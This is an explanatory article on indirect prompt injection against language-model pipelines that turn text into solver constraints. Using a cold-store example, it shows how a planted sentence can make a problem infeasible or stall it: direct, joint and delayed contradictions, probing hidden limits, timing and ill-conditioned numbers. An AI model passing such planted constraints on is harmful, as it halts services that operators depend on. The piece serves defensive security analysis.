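# Injected contradictory constraints that make optimisation problems infeasible as a denial-of-service attack

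## How does a sentence in a document become a constraint that a solver enforces?

Mathematical optimisation means choosing the best values for a set of quantities within given limits. Grid operators use it to set each generator's output, factories use it to schedule machines and staff, and many robots use it to plan their movements. The programs that do the calculation, called solvers, accept a problem only in exact mathematical form, and for decades specialists had to write that form by hand. In the past few years, researchers have passed much of this writing to large language models, which translate requests in ordinary language into mathematics.

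If the language model reads text that an outsider can write or edit, the outsider can insert a requirement. If that requirement contradicts the others, the problem becomes infeasible, meaning that no choice of values satisfies all its constraints at once. The solver then has no plan to return, and whatever depended on the plan stops, even though nobody has broken into anything and every safety limit is still in place.

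### What a solver works on

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe write optimisation problems in one standard form: minimise f0(x), subject to inequalities fi(x) ≤ 0 and equalities hi(x) = 0. The solver chooses values for the variables, x, that make the objective, f0, as small as possible. The objective is often a cost. Each inequality or equality is a constraint, a condition that x has to meet. A point that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the feasible points make up the feasible set.

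For example, the control system of a cold store might have to choose the cooling power in kilowatts for the next two hours, p1 for the first hour and p2 for the second. The cooling plant can deliver at most 50 kW, so 0 ≤ p1 ≤ 50 and 0 ≤ p2 ≤ 50. The goods need at least 60 kilowatt-hours of cooling in total, so p1 + p2 ≥ 60. The system's designers wrote these conditions themselves as fixed invariants, which are constraints that the solver must enforce regardless of the content of any text.

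The site manager then leaves a note asking for no more than 30 kW of cooling in the second hour. A language model reads the note and passes p2 ≤ 30 to the solver as an extracted constraint, meaning one that a language model derived from text.

The plan (40, 20), meaning 40 kW and then 20 kW, is valid because both numbers lie between 0 and 50, they add up to exactly 60, and 20 is below the manager's cap. On a graph of p2 against p1, the plans that satisfy the invariants form a triangle with corners at (10, 50), (50, 10) and (50, 50). The manager's note reduces this to a triangle a quarter of the size, with corners at (30, 30), (50, 10) and (50, 30). If the objective is to minimise energy use, the lowest possible total is 60 kilowatt-hours, which (40, 20) and every other point on the edge between (30, 30) and (50, 10) achieve.

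All the constraints so far are hard, which means that a plan that violates any of them is invalid. A plan may violate a soft constraint but incurs a penalty for doing so. To soften the manager's cap, a designer would replace it with p2 ≤ 30 + s, where s ≥ 0 is the slack (the amount by which the plan may exceed the cap), and add a penalty on s to the objective. The plan would then exceed 30 kW only if keeping to the cap would worsen the objective by more than the penalty, or if no plan could keep to it.

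When a solver stops, it reports a status. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, the documentation of a widely used commercial solver, lists seventeen of them, and four matter most here:

- *Optimal*: the solver has found a best feasible point, within its numerical tolerances.
- *Infeasible*: the solver has proved that no feasible point exists.
- *Unbounded*: the objective can improve without limit. This usually points to a modelling mistake, for instance a designer who asks for as much cooling as possible and forgets the 50 kW ceiling.
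- *Time limit*: the clock ran out before the solver finished.

A solver's status code does not always show whether a feasible solution exists. According to Gurobi, an "unbounded" status does not show this, and another code covers problems that are either infeasible or unbounded when the solver has not determined which. A separate list of Gurobi return codes distinguishes reaching the time limit with a feasible solution from reaching it without one. If the solver has found a feasible solution by then, the cold store gets a usable plan that may not be the cheapest. Otherwise it gets no plan, and nobody knows whether one exists.

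A solver could well run out of time on larger problems. The cold store's problem is a linear program, because its objective and constraints are all linear, and a solver solves it immediately. Many industrial problems also contain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a machine is on, and these turn a linear program into a mixed-integer linear program. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe that class as hard to solve in general.

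### From the note to the cooling plant

A language model extracts the requirement from the manager's note and writes it as a structured constraint. Software then merges that constraint with the fixed invariants, the solver looks for a plan, and the cooling plant carries the plan out.

Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, built an early version of the whole chain for robot arms. A user types a task such as stacking cubes. One language model splits the task into subtasks, and a second writes each subtask as an objective with constraints. For the subtask of moving above the blue cube without hitting the red and green ones, the objective is the squared distance from the gripper to its target position. The extracted constraint for the red cube is

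d_min − ‖x − x_red‖ ≤ 0,

where x is the position of the gripper, x_red that of the cube, and d_min half the length of a cube's side. The green cube gets the same formula. Ismail and colleagues then append constraints of their own, which keep the gripper above the table and bound its speed. A controller solves the combined problem again at every time step, using fresh measurements (engineers call this model predictive control), and a lower-level controller turns the resulting path into motor commands.

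The results from Ismail and colleagues show why designers want extracted constraints to bind. Over 50 simulated runs of the stacking task, the robot succeeded 92% of the time when the language model wrote constraints as well as an objective, and 50% when it wrote only the objective. Nearly all of the difference came from collisions, which spoiled 2% of runs with constraints and 48% without them. A system that treated text-derived constraints as suggestions would lose some of that benefit. But Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not verify the constraints the language model produces.

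Systems differ in how much freedom they give the language model at the extraction step. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2025) describes one that gives it very little. The software matches each sentence to a component in a map of the problem that experts drew up beforehand, the language model extracts the numbers, and expert-written templates build the formula. The system produced correct models for 90% of test instances, while the best method that asked a language model for everything in one step never exceeded 55% in any trial. In the cold store, a template of this kind would fix the form "power in hour t is at most c" and take only t and c from the text. This would prevent the text from adding constraints of other forms, but a wrong value of c could still do damage.

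*NED-Tree* (2026), a method for building nonlinear optimisation models from text, prompts a language model to go through the description sentence by sentence, turn each sentence into constraints or mark it "No constraints", and overlook nothing. This is sensible when the whole description comes from someone entitled to set requirements, but the model applies the same thoroughness to a sentence inserted by anyone else.

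The extracted requirement then takes a structured form. For the manager's note, the fields might be a variable (p2), a relation (≤), a value (30) and a unit (kW). The parser in *HELIOS* (2026), a system that plans spacecraft trajectories, writes every constraint as the same kind of object, with fields for position, time, type and target. None of those fields records who wrote the sentence, so in a format like this, a cap from the site manager and a cap from a stranger look identical after extraction.

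*EvoOpt-LLM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to add new business rules to an optimisation model for factory scheduling. A language model receives the existing optimisation model and a sentence stating the new rule. It adds variables and constraints to the end of the model and leaves the original objective and constraints unchanged. A staffing rule, for example, becomes a constraint that the workers needed by all running machines in a period may not exceed the workers available. He and colleagues call this operation "constraint injection", though they do not mean an attack. They present it as reliable, but they support this with only two worked cases and no measured success rate. They are right that the added constraints can only restrict the feasible region, which is the set of plans the solver can choose from.

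Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network*, applied the approach to electricity. An active distribution network is a local grid with its own solar panels, batteries and small generators. In their worked example, an operator asks for minimum power loss in one district, with voltages kept within safe limits. The first of three language models puts the district, the objective, the available equipment and any additional constraints between labelled tags. The second writes the mathematical formulation over six rounds of dialogue. It turns the operator's phrase about safe voltages into V_min² ≤ v ≤ V_max², which must hold for the squared voltage v at every point of the network. The third writes code for a commercial solver. The resulting plan returned the voltages to their permitted range and cut losses by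 12.6%.

Yang and colleagues tested 30 requests three times each. With the stronger of their two main language models, the code ran at the first attempt in 98% of the 90 tests. That figure measures only whether the code runs. Human experts graded correctness separately and gave the full system close to full marks, but the remaining errors included terms the model had added or left out.

Such errors matter more in this system than in the robot one, where Ismail and colleagues append the safety limits to whatever the language model has written. In the distribution-network system, the language model also writes the equipment limits and the power-flow equations, copying them from knowledge that the designers put in its prompts. If the model omits a limit, the solver never receives it, so these limits are not strictly fixed invariants.

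### Who writes the text

Both of these systems take their text from an authorised user. The danger begins when designers connect such a system to documents that other people can write. Suppose the cold store's software reads the manager's notes from a shared mailbox that also receives delivery notices from haulage firms. Anyone who can send a delivery notice can then add a sentence to the language model's input.

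Prompt injection is text that someone without authority puts in a model's input and that the model treats as an instruction or requirement. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, which arrives through external sources such as websites or files. The delivery notice is an indirect injection.

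The language model's job in this pipeline is to find requirements in text, and the hostile sentence supplies one. Unlike a chatbot tricked into ignoring its instructions, the model can follow its instructions perfectly and still pass on a constraint that nobody with authority wanted.

### What the fixed invariants protect

Let F be the set of plans that satisfy the fixed invariants and E the set that satisfy the extracted constraints. The solver searches their overlap, F ∩ E, so any plan it returns is also in F. That plan therefore respects the 50 kW ceiling and delivers the 60 kWh, whatever the text contains. This guarantee holds even if the language model's output is wrong or deliberately misleading, provided that the designers' own code adds the invariants after the language model has finished and that the invariants are correct.

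Availability, however, requires the overlap to contain at least one plan. F alone cannot ensure this, because E depends on the text. The cold store's invariants already force p2 to be at least 10, since p1 can contribute no more than 50 of the required 60, so a sentence that limits the second hour to less than 10 kW leaves no plan. Every hard constraint is equally binding, so the solver will not drop either the invariants or the sentence's constraint. It reports that the problem is infeasible and stops, and the surrounding software has to decide what the cooling plant does next.

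Stricter safety limits make this worse. Each invariant a designer adds shrinks F or leaves it unchanged, and a smaller F is easier for a stray or malicious constraint to rule out entirely.

A denial of service is an attack that stops a system from doing its job, without necessarily stealing or altering anything. The *denial of service (DoS)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes delaying time-critical operations and adds that "time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. A constraint that only slows the solver until it misses its deadline therefore also counts. The IADC Lexicon's *Denial of Service* entry reproduces a note from an industrial-automation standard saying that the term can refer to loss of process function, not just loss of data communications. The cold store has lost process function in this sense, because it has no cooling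 plan even though the network is up, the language model is responding and the solver is running correctly.

Control engineers have a general defence against unreliable language models, but it does not cover this case. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor, resetting goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven guarantees keeps the physical system stable. They treat the language model's mistakes as a bounded disturbance. If the control action varies smoothly with the model's output, a small error in the output causes only a small error in the action. They also call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the field's central open problem.

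The reasoning about small errors does not cover a contradiction. As the cap on p2 falls from 30, fewer plans are valid. At 10 only (50, 10) is left, and at 9.9 no plan is valid, so the bound has no control action to apply to. In Du and Chan's model, the controller keeps the last settings it received if the language model fails to respond, but here the language model has responded on time and in the correct format.

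## How can one added constraint make a solvable problem infeasible?

An attacker can leave the cold store without a plan just by getting a sentence into a document that the language model reads. NIST (2025) calls this capability resource control in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. It requires far less access than other capabilities in the taxonomy, such as tampering with a model's training data or changing its parameters. A haulage firm that sends delivery notices to the cold store's shared mailbox has only resource control. It cannot edit the fixed invariants, query the language model directly or see the plan the solver returns.

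This is enough because, as NIST points out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sort a model's inputs by trust. Most research treats developer and user prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, with retrieval databases somewhere in between. The extracted constraint does not record how trusted its source was.

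Security researchers usually grade attackers by how much they know about the model. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 assume no access to the model's internals. For this attack, knowledge of the invariants matters more. An attacker who doesn't know about the 60 kilowatt-hour minimum can still guess that a cold store needs some cooling, and cap it near zero. That makes the problem infeasible, but the cap looks odd to anyone who checks. An attacker who knows the minimum can cap the total at 59, which looks like an ordinary instruction.

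An attacker could also find the figure by trial and error. The plant can deliver between 0 and 100 kilowatt-hours over the two hours, and each attempt at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so seven attempts narrow it to less than one kilowatt-hour. But the attacker would have to see from outside whether each attempt had stopped the plant, and the staff would have to ignore several outages.

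NIST classifies this kind of outage as an availability breakdown. A competitor might profit when a cold store has to turn deliveries away, and an extortionist could demand money to end the outage. Other attackers may be more interested in the response, for instance if they expect staff to remove an inconvenient limit to get the plant running again.

Researchers have paid little attention to such attacks. Thirty of the 37 papers concern attacks on integrity, which make a system do the wrong thing. Only two concern attacks on availability, and in both the attack overloads the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that defences and benchmarks largely overlook tasks in which a system has to act on what it reads. The cold store's task is one of these, because a filter that removed every requirement from incoming documents would stop the attack but also discard the manager's note.

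### Contradictions without an attacker

Many contradictions have innocent causes. The manager may misread a meter and ask for too little cooling. The language model may drop a digit and turn a cap of 80 into 8. An electricity supplier may announce a real shortage that the designers never planned for. The extracted constraint is then correct, and no valid plan exists.

A harmless inequality that makes a problem infeasible can have the same form as a hostile one, and the solver returns the same status for both. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on solvers whose inputs come from a neural network. They found that the solver in an autonomous-driving task could fail even without an attack. An infeasible problem is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

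A mistaken note stays the same until someone corrects it, but an attacker can reword a rejected sentence, send it from another address or wait for a busier day. Designers have to make the system survive both kinds of contradiction, and repairs that work well against mistakes may fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Direct contradiction

The simplest hostile constraint conflicts with a single invariant. Suppose the language model extracts p1 + p2 ≤ 40 from a delivery notice. The invariant requires p1 + p2 ≥ 60, or equivalently −p1 − p2 ≤ −60. Adding the two "≤" inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20, which is false, so no plan can satisfy both.

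Every infeasible set of linear constraints has a proof of this kind. Multiplying the constraints by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives a false statement, a result known as Farkas' lemma. For a problem as small as the cold store's, a solver finds the proof almost immediately.

Any cap on the total below 60 also makes the problem infeasible, while a cap of exactly 60 still allows the cheapest plans. The operator cannot tell from plans produced with a cap just above 60 that a slightly lower cap would make the problem infeasible.

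### Joint contradiction

Suppose the notice yields the constraint p1 ≤ 20. This can be satisfied together with the invariants if the plant runs at 20 kW in the first hour and 40 kW in the second. But the manager has already capped the second hour at 30 kW, so the two caps together allow at most 50 kilowatt-hours, less than the required 60.

Any two of these three constraints can be satisfied together. Without the notice, (30, 30) is valid, and without the manager's cap, (20, 40) is valid. If the goods needed no cooling, the plant could stay off. A check that compares each new constraint only with the invariants would therefore pass the hostile cap, because the cap is consistent with them.

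The manager's request to limit the second hour to 30 kW also makes the attacker's task easier. Before that request, only a first-hour cap below 10 kW could make the problem infeasible. Now any first-hour cap below 30 kW makes it infeasible. A system that serves many users at once therefore gives an attacker more constraints to exploit than one that serves a single manager.

If the notice arrives before the manager's request, the problem stays feasible until the request arrives. The legitimate request then appears to have caused the infeasibility, and software that rejects whichever message arrived last would reject it.

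An attacker who can write in two places doesn't need the manager. One document could cap the first hour at 25 kW, and another could cap the second at 25 kW. Either cap alone is compatible with the invariants, but together they leave a shortfall of ten kilowatt-hours.

A contradiction can involve more constraints in a larger problem. In a linear problem with n variables, a contradiction that disappears when any one of its constraints is removed can involve up to n + 1 constraints. The limit is three for the cold store, but it could be thousands for a factory schedule. Someone reading the constraints one at a time would see nothing wrong with any of them.

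### Delayed contradiction

Some planners plan only a short way ahead and solve a new problem at every step. Suppose the cold store's planner considers one hour at a time and checks the total only in the last hour. In the first hour it receives p1 ≤ 5 and accepts it, because 5 kW is within the equipment's limits. Even if the plant runs at the full 5 kW that hour, it needs 55 kW in the second hour and can produce only 50.

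By that time the injected constraint has expired. The second-hour problem requires p2 ≥ 55, the designers' demand less the cooling already delivered, and p2 ≤ 50, the designers' ceiling. Deleting the delivery notice now would not make the problem feasible. A tool that searched the current problem for conflicting constraints would report fixed invariants, or perhaps the manager's 30 kW cap, but not the notice.

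Control engineers know this failure well, and it also happens without hostile input. They call the missing property recursive feasibility, meaning that a problem with a solution now will still have one at the next step. In a worked example in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a controller that plans five steps ahead finds a valid plan and carries out its first move, after which no available input can keep the system within its limits. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) gives a case in which the problem has a solution at two successive steps and none at the third. With a shorter planning horizon, a controller acts more aggressively and commits to moves before the limit it will hit comes within that horizon.

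A planner that covered both hours would detect the problem with p1 ≤ 5 at once, because the first hour has to supply at least 10 of the 60 kilowatt-hours. Designers who have to keep the horizon short can add a condition on where each plan must end, which control engineers call a terminal set. The tutorial's example omits this condition to show what goes wrong without it. For the cold store, the plant would have to deliver at least 10 kilowatt-hours by the end of the first hour. The one-hour planner would then report p1 ≤ 5 as infeasible while there was still time to respond.

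Such guarantees hold only if the later constraints are the ones the designers assumed, and a system that accepts new constraints from text while it runs doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the plant is following the plan (40, 20) and has finished the first hour. If a notice now caps the second hour at 15 kW, the plant can't schedule the remaining 20 kilowatt-hours. The same cap would have been harmless an hour earlier, because the planner could have chosen (45, 15). An attacker who controls the timing can therefore use a less strict cap. After the first hour, any second-hour cap below 20 kW makes the problem infeasible, but a cap sent in advance would have had to be below 10 kW.

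### When the solver does not answer

An "infeasible" status means the solver has proved that no plan satisfies all the constraints, so no other correct solver could find one, however fast the computer. In a stall, the solver runs out of time before it finds a usable plan, and a faster computer or a different algorithm might still find one.

Stalls are mostly a risk for problems with yes-or-no decisions. According to *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021), all leading solvers for such problems use a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets each decision take fractional values, so that a compressor could be half on, and solves the resulting linear program. If the answer has a compressor half on, the solver splits the problem into one branch with that compressor off and one with it on, and repeats the process in each. It stops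 exploring a branch when even the fractional version has no solution, when the answer has no fractional decisions, or when the branch cannot beat a plan already found. It finishes when no open branches remain.

This process can take a very long time on an infeasible problem. Suppose the cold store's 50 kW come from 25 identical compressors, each either off or running at 2 kW, and an extracted constraint demands exactly 25 kW. Whole compressors can supply only an even number of kilowatts, so the demand is impossible to meet. But the fractional version can meet it with twelve and a half compressors, and it still has a solution until the solver has fixed at least 13 of the 25. The search must therefore open at least 2^13, or 8,192, branches. That is little work for a computer, but for a site with 101 such compressors and a demand for 101 kW, the minimum is 2^51, more than two quadrillion.

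A commercial solver would probably catch this particular case before it began branching, since dividing the equation by 2 shows that it would require running half a compressor. But *Column basis reduction, and decomposable knapsack problems* (2008) proves that the weakness extends to equations with much less regular numbers. Ordinary branch and bound, which branches on one variable at a time, needs a large number of branches if a single split on a combined quantity, such as the number of running compressors, would prove the problem infeasible and the weights in that quantity are small and fairly similar. Dey and colleagues report that most commercial solvers branch on one variable at a time.

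Other problems have a solution that is very hard to find. In the market split problem, a company divides its retailers between two divisions so that the demand for each product splits in a chosen proportion. With seven products and 60 retailers, the problem has seven equations and 60 yes-or-no variables. In *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration*, Wassermann (2025) tested a public collection of these problems, all built to have at least one solution. In the versions with the largest numbers, every problem he tested with up to eleven products had exactly one solution. For a problem with 60 retailers, this means only one of about 10^18 possible divisions is valid.

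Conventional software can reportedly solve problems with up to seven products. *GPU accelerated variant of Schroeppel-Shamir's algorithm for solving the market split problem* (2025) presents a method that runs partly on graphics processors and solves problems with ten products and 90 retailers in under a day on average. Wassermann reached 14 products on one processor of an ordinary computer, using a different mathematical method. Whether such a problem stalls therefore depends heavily on the solver.

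An attacker would struggle to send such a problem through a delivery notice, because even the seven-product version contains 420 coefficients, and a language model extracting constraints from prose would have to get every one right. An attacker would more plausibly target a schedule that the solver already barely finishes in time, and add one constraint that ties many decisions together. The effect would be hard to predict without a copy of the solver and the problem. A contradiction is a much surer way to cause an outage, although a stall helps the attacker by leaving no proof of a conflict to examine.

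Badly scaled numbers cause a different problem. Suppose two extracted constraints are p1 + p2 = 60 and p1 + 1.0000001 p2 = 60.000002. Subtracting the first from the second gives p2 = 20, so the only exact solution is (40, 20). If the last figure were 60.00001 instead, p2 would have to be 100, which exceeds the manager's cap of 30, and no plan would be valid. Solvers ignore violations smaller than a set tolerance, often around one millionth. At that tolerance, the original pair accepts any p2 from 10 to 30, so the answer depends more on rounding than on what anyone requested.

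Wong and colleagues exploited an extreme form of this. In their threat model, the attacker knows the neural network's weights and searches for an input that makes the solver's equations no longer independent. The solver then returns an undefined value ("not a number"), and the software that receives it may behave unpredictably. A text-driven pipeline could be easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can write numbers directly into the document instead of searching for an image that produces them. Templates that limit units and ranges would remove much of that freedom.

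The surrounding software can also prolong a quick failure by retrying. If it treats an infeasible result as a temporary fault, it may have the language model extract the constraints again from the same text, which reproduces the contradiction. If each attempt reaches a five-minute time limit, one attempt and five retries take 30 minutes, half of the cold store's first hour.

A stall can begin before the solver receives anything. NIST describes injected prompts that tell a model to do a time-consuming task before it answers. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that five crafted requests a minute were enough to degrade a language-model service running on 16 processors.

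### Why the solver needs a time limit

Designers need a time limit because the known guarantees for integer problems are too weak to let them calculate in advance how long the solver might take. Reis and Rothvoss (2023) proved in *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming* that a randomised algorithm can solve any integer program with n variables in time (log 2n)^O(n). This was a theoretical advance, but the bound still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and the O in the exponent leaves a constant unspecified, so designers could not derive a five-minute deadline from it.

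Recent progress has not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than the hypothesis allowed. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm brings nothing new for subset sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Subset sum is the market split problem with a single product. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, which is about a billion steps for 60 numbers and about 10^30 for 200.

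No one knows whether an efficient method exists for all such problems. This is the P versus NP question, and Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He adds that even if no efficient method exists, solvers may still work well on the problems people care about. That is reassuring for a factory that solves similar schedules every day, but less so for one that lets strangers add constraints, because a record of fast solutions covers only the problems seen in normal use.

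A time limit keeps one slow problem from holding up the plant indefinitely. The operator may still have a plan when time runs out, because solvers often find a valid plan long before they can prove it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an extreme case. Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, but researchers didn't prove that no shorter one existed until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. The route was usable as soon as it was found, so an attacker would gain little by delaying a proof of that kind.

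If the solver's time limit is short, staff learn of a failure while they can still act on it, but an attacker needs to slow the solver only slightly to cause one. A longer limit allows more of the difficult but legitimate problems to finish, but each successful stall uses up more of the hour in which the plant should have been cooling.

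## Has anyone shown such an attack working?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole attack, in which a planted sentence is extracted as a constraint and makes the solver's problem infeasible. Researchers have tested parts of it separately. They have made solvers fail by tampering with their inputs, misled language models with planted text, and slowed models enough that their answers could miss a deadline.

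The closest work is *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), which studies systems where a language model explains a solver's result to a user. The attacker plants text in a document the model reads, as the haulage firm does in the cold store. But the threat model assumes that the solver received the correct problem and returned the right verdict. The attacker only tries to make the model tell the user the opposite of what the solver found. In a stealthier version, the model states the correct verdict but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

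In the cold store, the solver might return the plan (40, 20) while the manager gets a message from the model that no plan exists. If the manager then stopped the plant, the attacker would have caused an outage without changing any constraints. Software that reads the solver's status code directly would avoid this error, but it would not help if an extracted constraint had made the problem infeasible.

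### Attacks on the solver

The attack by Wong and colleagues, first posted in 2022, targets systems in which a neural network supplies some of a solver's constraints. In their driving test, the network takes the car's current state and a picture of a traffic sign, and outputs equations, Ax = b, for the car's speed and acceleration. For a stop sign, the equations should set the target speed to zero. The designers add the car's physical limits separately, and the network cannot change them. The cold store also combines extracted constraints with fixed ones, but the extracted constraints come from a note instead of a picture.

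The attacker can alter the picture but not the car's state or its physical limits. The attacker knows the network's weights (a white-box attack), so they can calculate how each pixel affects the matrix A and adjust the pixels step by step until A becomes singular. Its equations are then no longer independent, as with p1 + p2 = 60 and 2p1 + 2p2 = 120, and the solver returns an undefined value.

Wong and colleagues tried three ways of making the matrix A singular. The first was to find an input that turns a whole row or column of A into zeros. The second was to push A towards the nearest singular matrix. The third was to increase the condition number, which measures how close a matrix is to being singular and is infinite when it is singular. They tested the attacks on the driving task, synthetic problems of two sizes, and a small Sudoku variant in which the network has to read the rules from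 an image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an undefined value.

| Test | Zero row or column | Closest singular matrix | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 equations and 50 variables | 100 | 0.67 | 85.33 |
| Synthetic, 50 equations and 50 variables | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.67 | 53.33 |
| Speed planning | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The crudest method worked best. The closest singular matrix should have been an easier target in theory, but rounding errors left it slightly non-singular.

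Their defence caps the matrix's condition number at a chosen value, B. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and the singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Before the solver runs, the software computes these values, raises any that would push the condition number above B, and rebuilds the matrix. Every attack failed with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly when B was well chosen, and in the driving test it improved the results even without an attack.

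That 0% success rate covers only undefined values. Adjusting the matrix prevents a numerical breakdown, but it cannot reconcile contradictory requirements. Suppose the cold store's software extracts both p1 + p2 = 60 and p1 + p2 = 40. The matrix is singular and no plan satisfies both. With B = 100, the defence could change the equations to 1.01p1 + 0.99p2 = 60 and 0.99p1 + 1.01p2 = 40, whose only solution is 525 kW in the first hour and −475 kW in the second. The invariants rule that out, so the problem remains infeasible.

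An appendix to the same work describes an attack closer to the cold store's problem, which makes a set of inequalities, Ax ≤ b, infeasible. By Farkas' lemma, the set is infeasible exactly when there are non-negative multipliers, y, for which Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0. Wong and colleagues measured how far the current constraints were from having such multipliers, then altered the network's input to bring that distance to zero.

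The search in the appendix shows that an attacker can make a neural network produce contradictory constraints, but only on synthetic problems with two inequalities in two variables. Larger problems required a slower solver that sometimes failed even without an attack, and the paper leaves those cases to future work.

While testing, they also found that qpth, the solver library they used, returned a wrong answer without warning when inequalities contradicted each other. Another tool, CVXPY, correctly reported that the problem was infeasible. The protection that fixed invariants give the cold store depends on the solver detecting when it cannot satisfy them. A solver with this bug could return a plan for 40 kilowatt-hours, and the plant would carry it out. The plant could catch the error by checking every plan against the invariants before acting on it, but it would still need a fallback. Wong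 and colleagues doubt that any fixed default action would be safe in a setting as varied as driving.

### How small a change is enough?

Grid operators routinely solve a problem called DC optimal power flow (DC-OPF), which uses a simplified linear model of the grid to find the cheapest set of generator outputs that doesn't overload a generator or a line. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) looked for the smallest change in electricity demand that would leave no valid plan, even if every generator could adjust its output freely within its limits.

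They write the grid's constraints as Ap + Bδ + c ≤ 0, where p is the generators' output and δ lists the changes in demand. Farkas' lemma then gives the attack:

minimise δᵀδ, subject to μ ≥ 0, Aᵀμ = 0 and μᵀ(Bδ + c) > 0.

For any given δ, a computer can quickly check whether a valid plan exists. Finding the smallest δ is much harder because the last condition multiplies δ by the multipliers, μ, which are also unknown. On a grid with 14 buses (connection points), Gurobi ran for an hour without proving that an attack had to be larger than zero.

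Chevalier and Wheeler therefore bounded the size of the smallest attack from above and below. Any harmful δ they found gave an upper bound. For the lower bound, they searched for a rule that adjusts the generators as demand changes and keeps the plan valid for every change up to a certain size, which proves that no smaller attack exists. On six of seven test grids, the two bounds agreed to within 1%, and computing them took less than half a second. On the largest grid, with 118 buses, the rule covered attacks up to a squared size of 0.409, while the smallest known attack had a squared size of 0.580.

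The smallest attack on the 57-bus grid consisted of slight increases and decreases in many loads. This is partly because the squared size of an attack is the sum of the squares of its changes, so spreading a change over many loads makes the attack smaller. With the manager's cap in place, the cold store can deliver at most 80 kilowatt-hours, so demand has to rise by just over 20 to make the problem infeasible. A rise of 20 from one customer has a squared size of 400, while a rise of 2 from each of ten customers has a squared size of 40.

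The study is good evidence that a realistic optimisation problem can be close to infeasibility in ways that are hard to see, but it is weaker evidence about attacks through text. The calculation requires full knowledge of the grid, and Chevalier and Wheeler say that their method will not scale well to networks with many thousands of nodes. Their attacker also changes the numbers in existing constraints. An attacker who can add a new hard constraint doesn't need such precision, except to avoid notice.

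### Planners that return a bad plan

An earlier experiment affected an optimiser without sending it any false data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) simulated a robot flying through a field of obstacles while a hostile robot moved nearby. The target robot's planner had to avoid the hostile robot, so the hostile robot's position became part of the optimisation problem. The attacker knew the map and the target's position but not how the planner worked. It chose positions likely to push the target sharply off course. Vemprala and Kapoor took such deviations as a sign that the planner's problem had become badly conditioned.

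They tested two planners in several configurations, with 100 trials each. On a map dense with obstacles, the target reached its goal in 84% to 100% of trials without the attacker and in 10% to 53% with it. When the attacker instead moved in a random straight line, the target still succeeded in 90% of trials, so the attacker's presence alone does not explain the drop. Most failures were collisions with fixed obstacles, while the two robots collided in at most 8% of trials. The attack also made the planners work longer. In one sample trial, 40% of one planner's replanning steps and 30% of the other's took more iterations than any step did without the attacker.

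These planners treat collision avoidance as a soft constraint, adding a penalty for collisions to the objective, so they can return a path that crashes the robot into an obstacle. A planner with hard constraints might instead have found no path or run out of time, but Vemprala and Kapoor left such planners to future work. Raising the collision penalty helped, but the target still failed in about half the trials. Designers who soften a safety limit to avoid outages may therefore get unsafe plans instead.

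### Will the model pass on the planted text?

In all three studies, the attacker reaches the solver without going through a language model. Someone attacking a cold store can only insert a sentence in a delivery notice, so the attack depends on how the language model handles that sentence.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how often planted text takes over an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a banking system. The researchers combined ordinary tasks with malicious ones in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, to make 80 test cases. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious task, for example by sending an email the user had not asked for.

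The paper's most effective method uses a second language model to write the planted text, check the target's response and try again. It succeeded in 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 4.7% against GPT-5, which was among the strongest models at the time. But over four independent rounds of attack on GPT-5, it worked at least once in 30% of the test cases, and roughly one attempt in six succeeded in those cases. A cold store gives its model much the same task every day, so its risk depends more on whether that task is one of the vulnerable ones than on the average rate.

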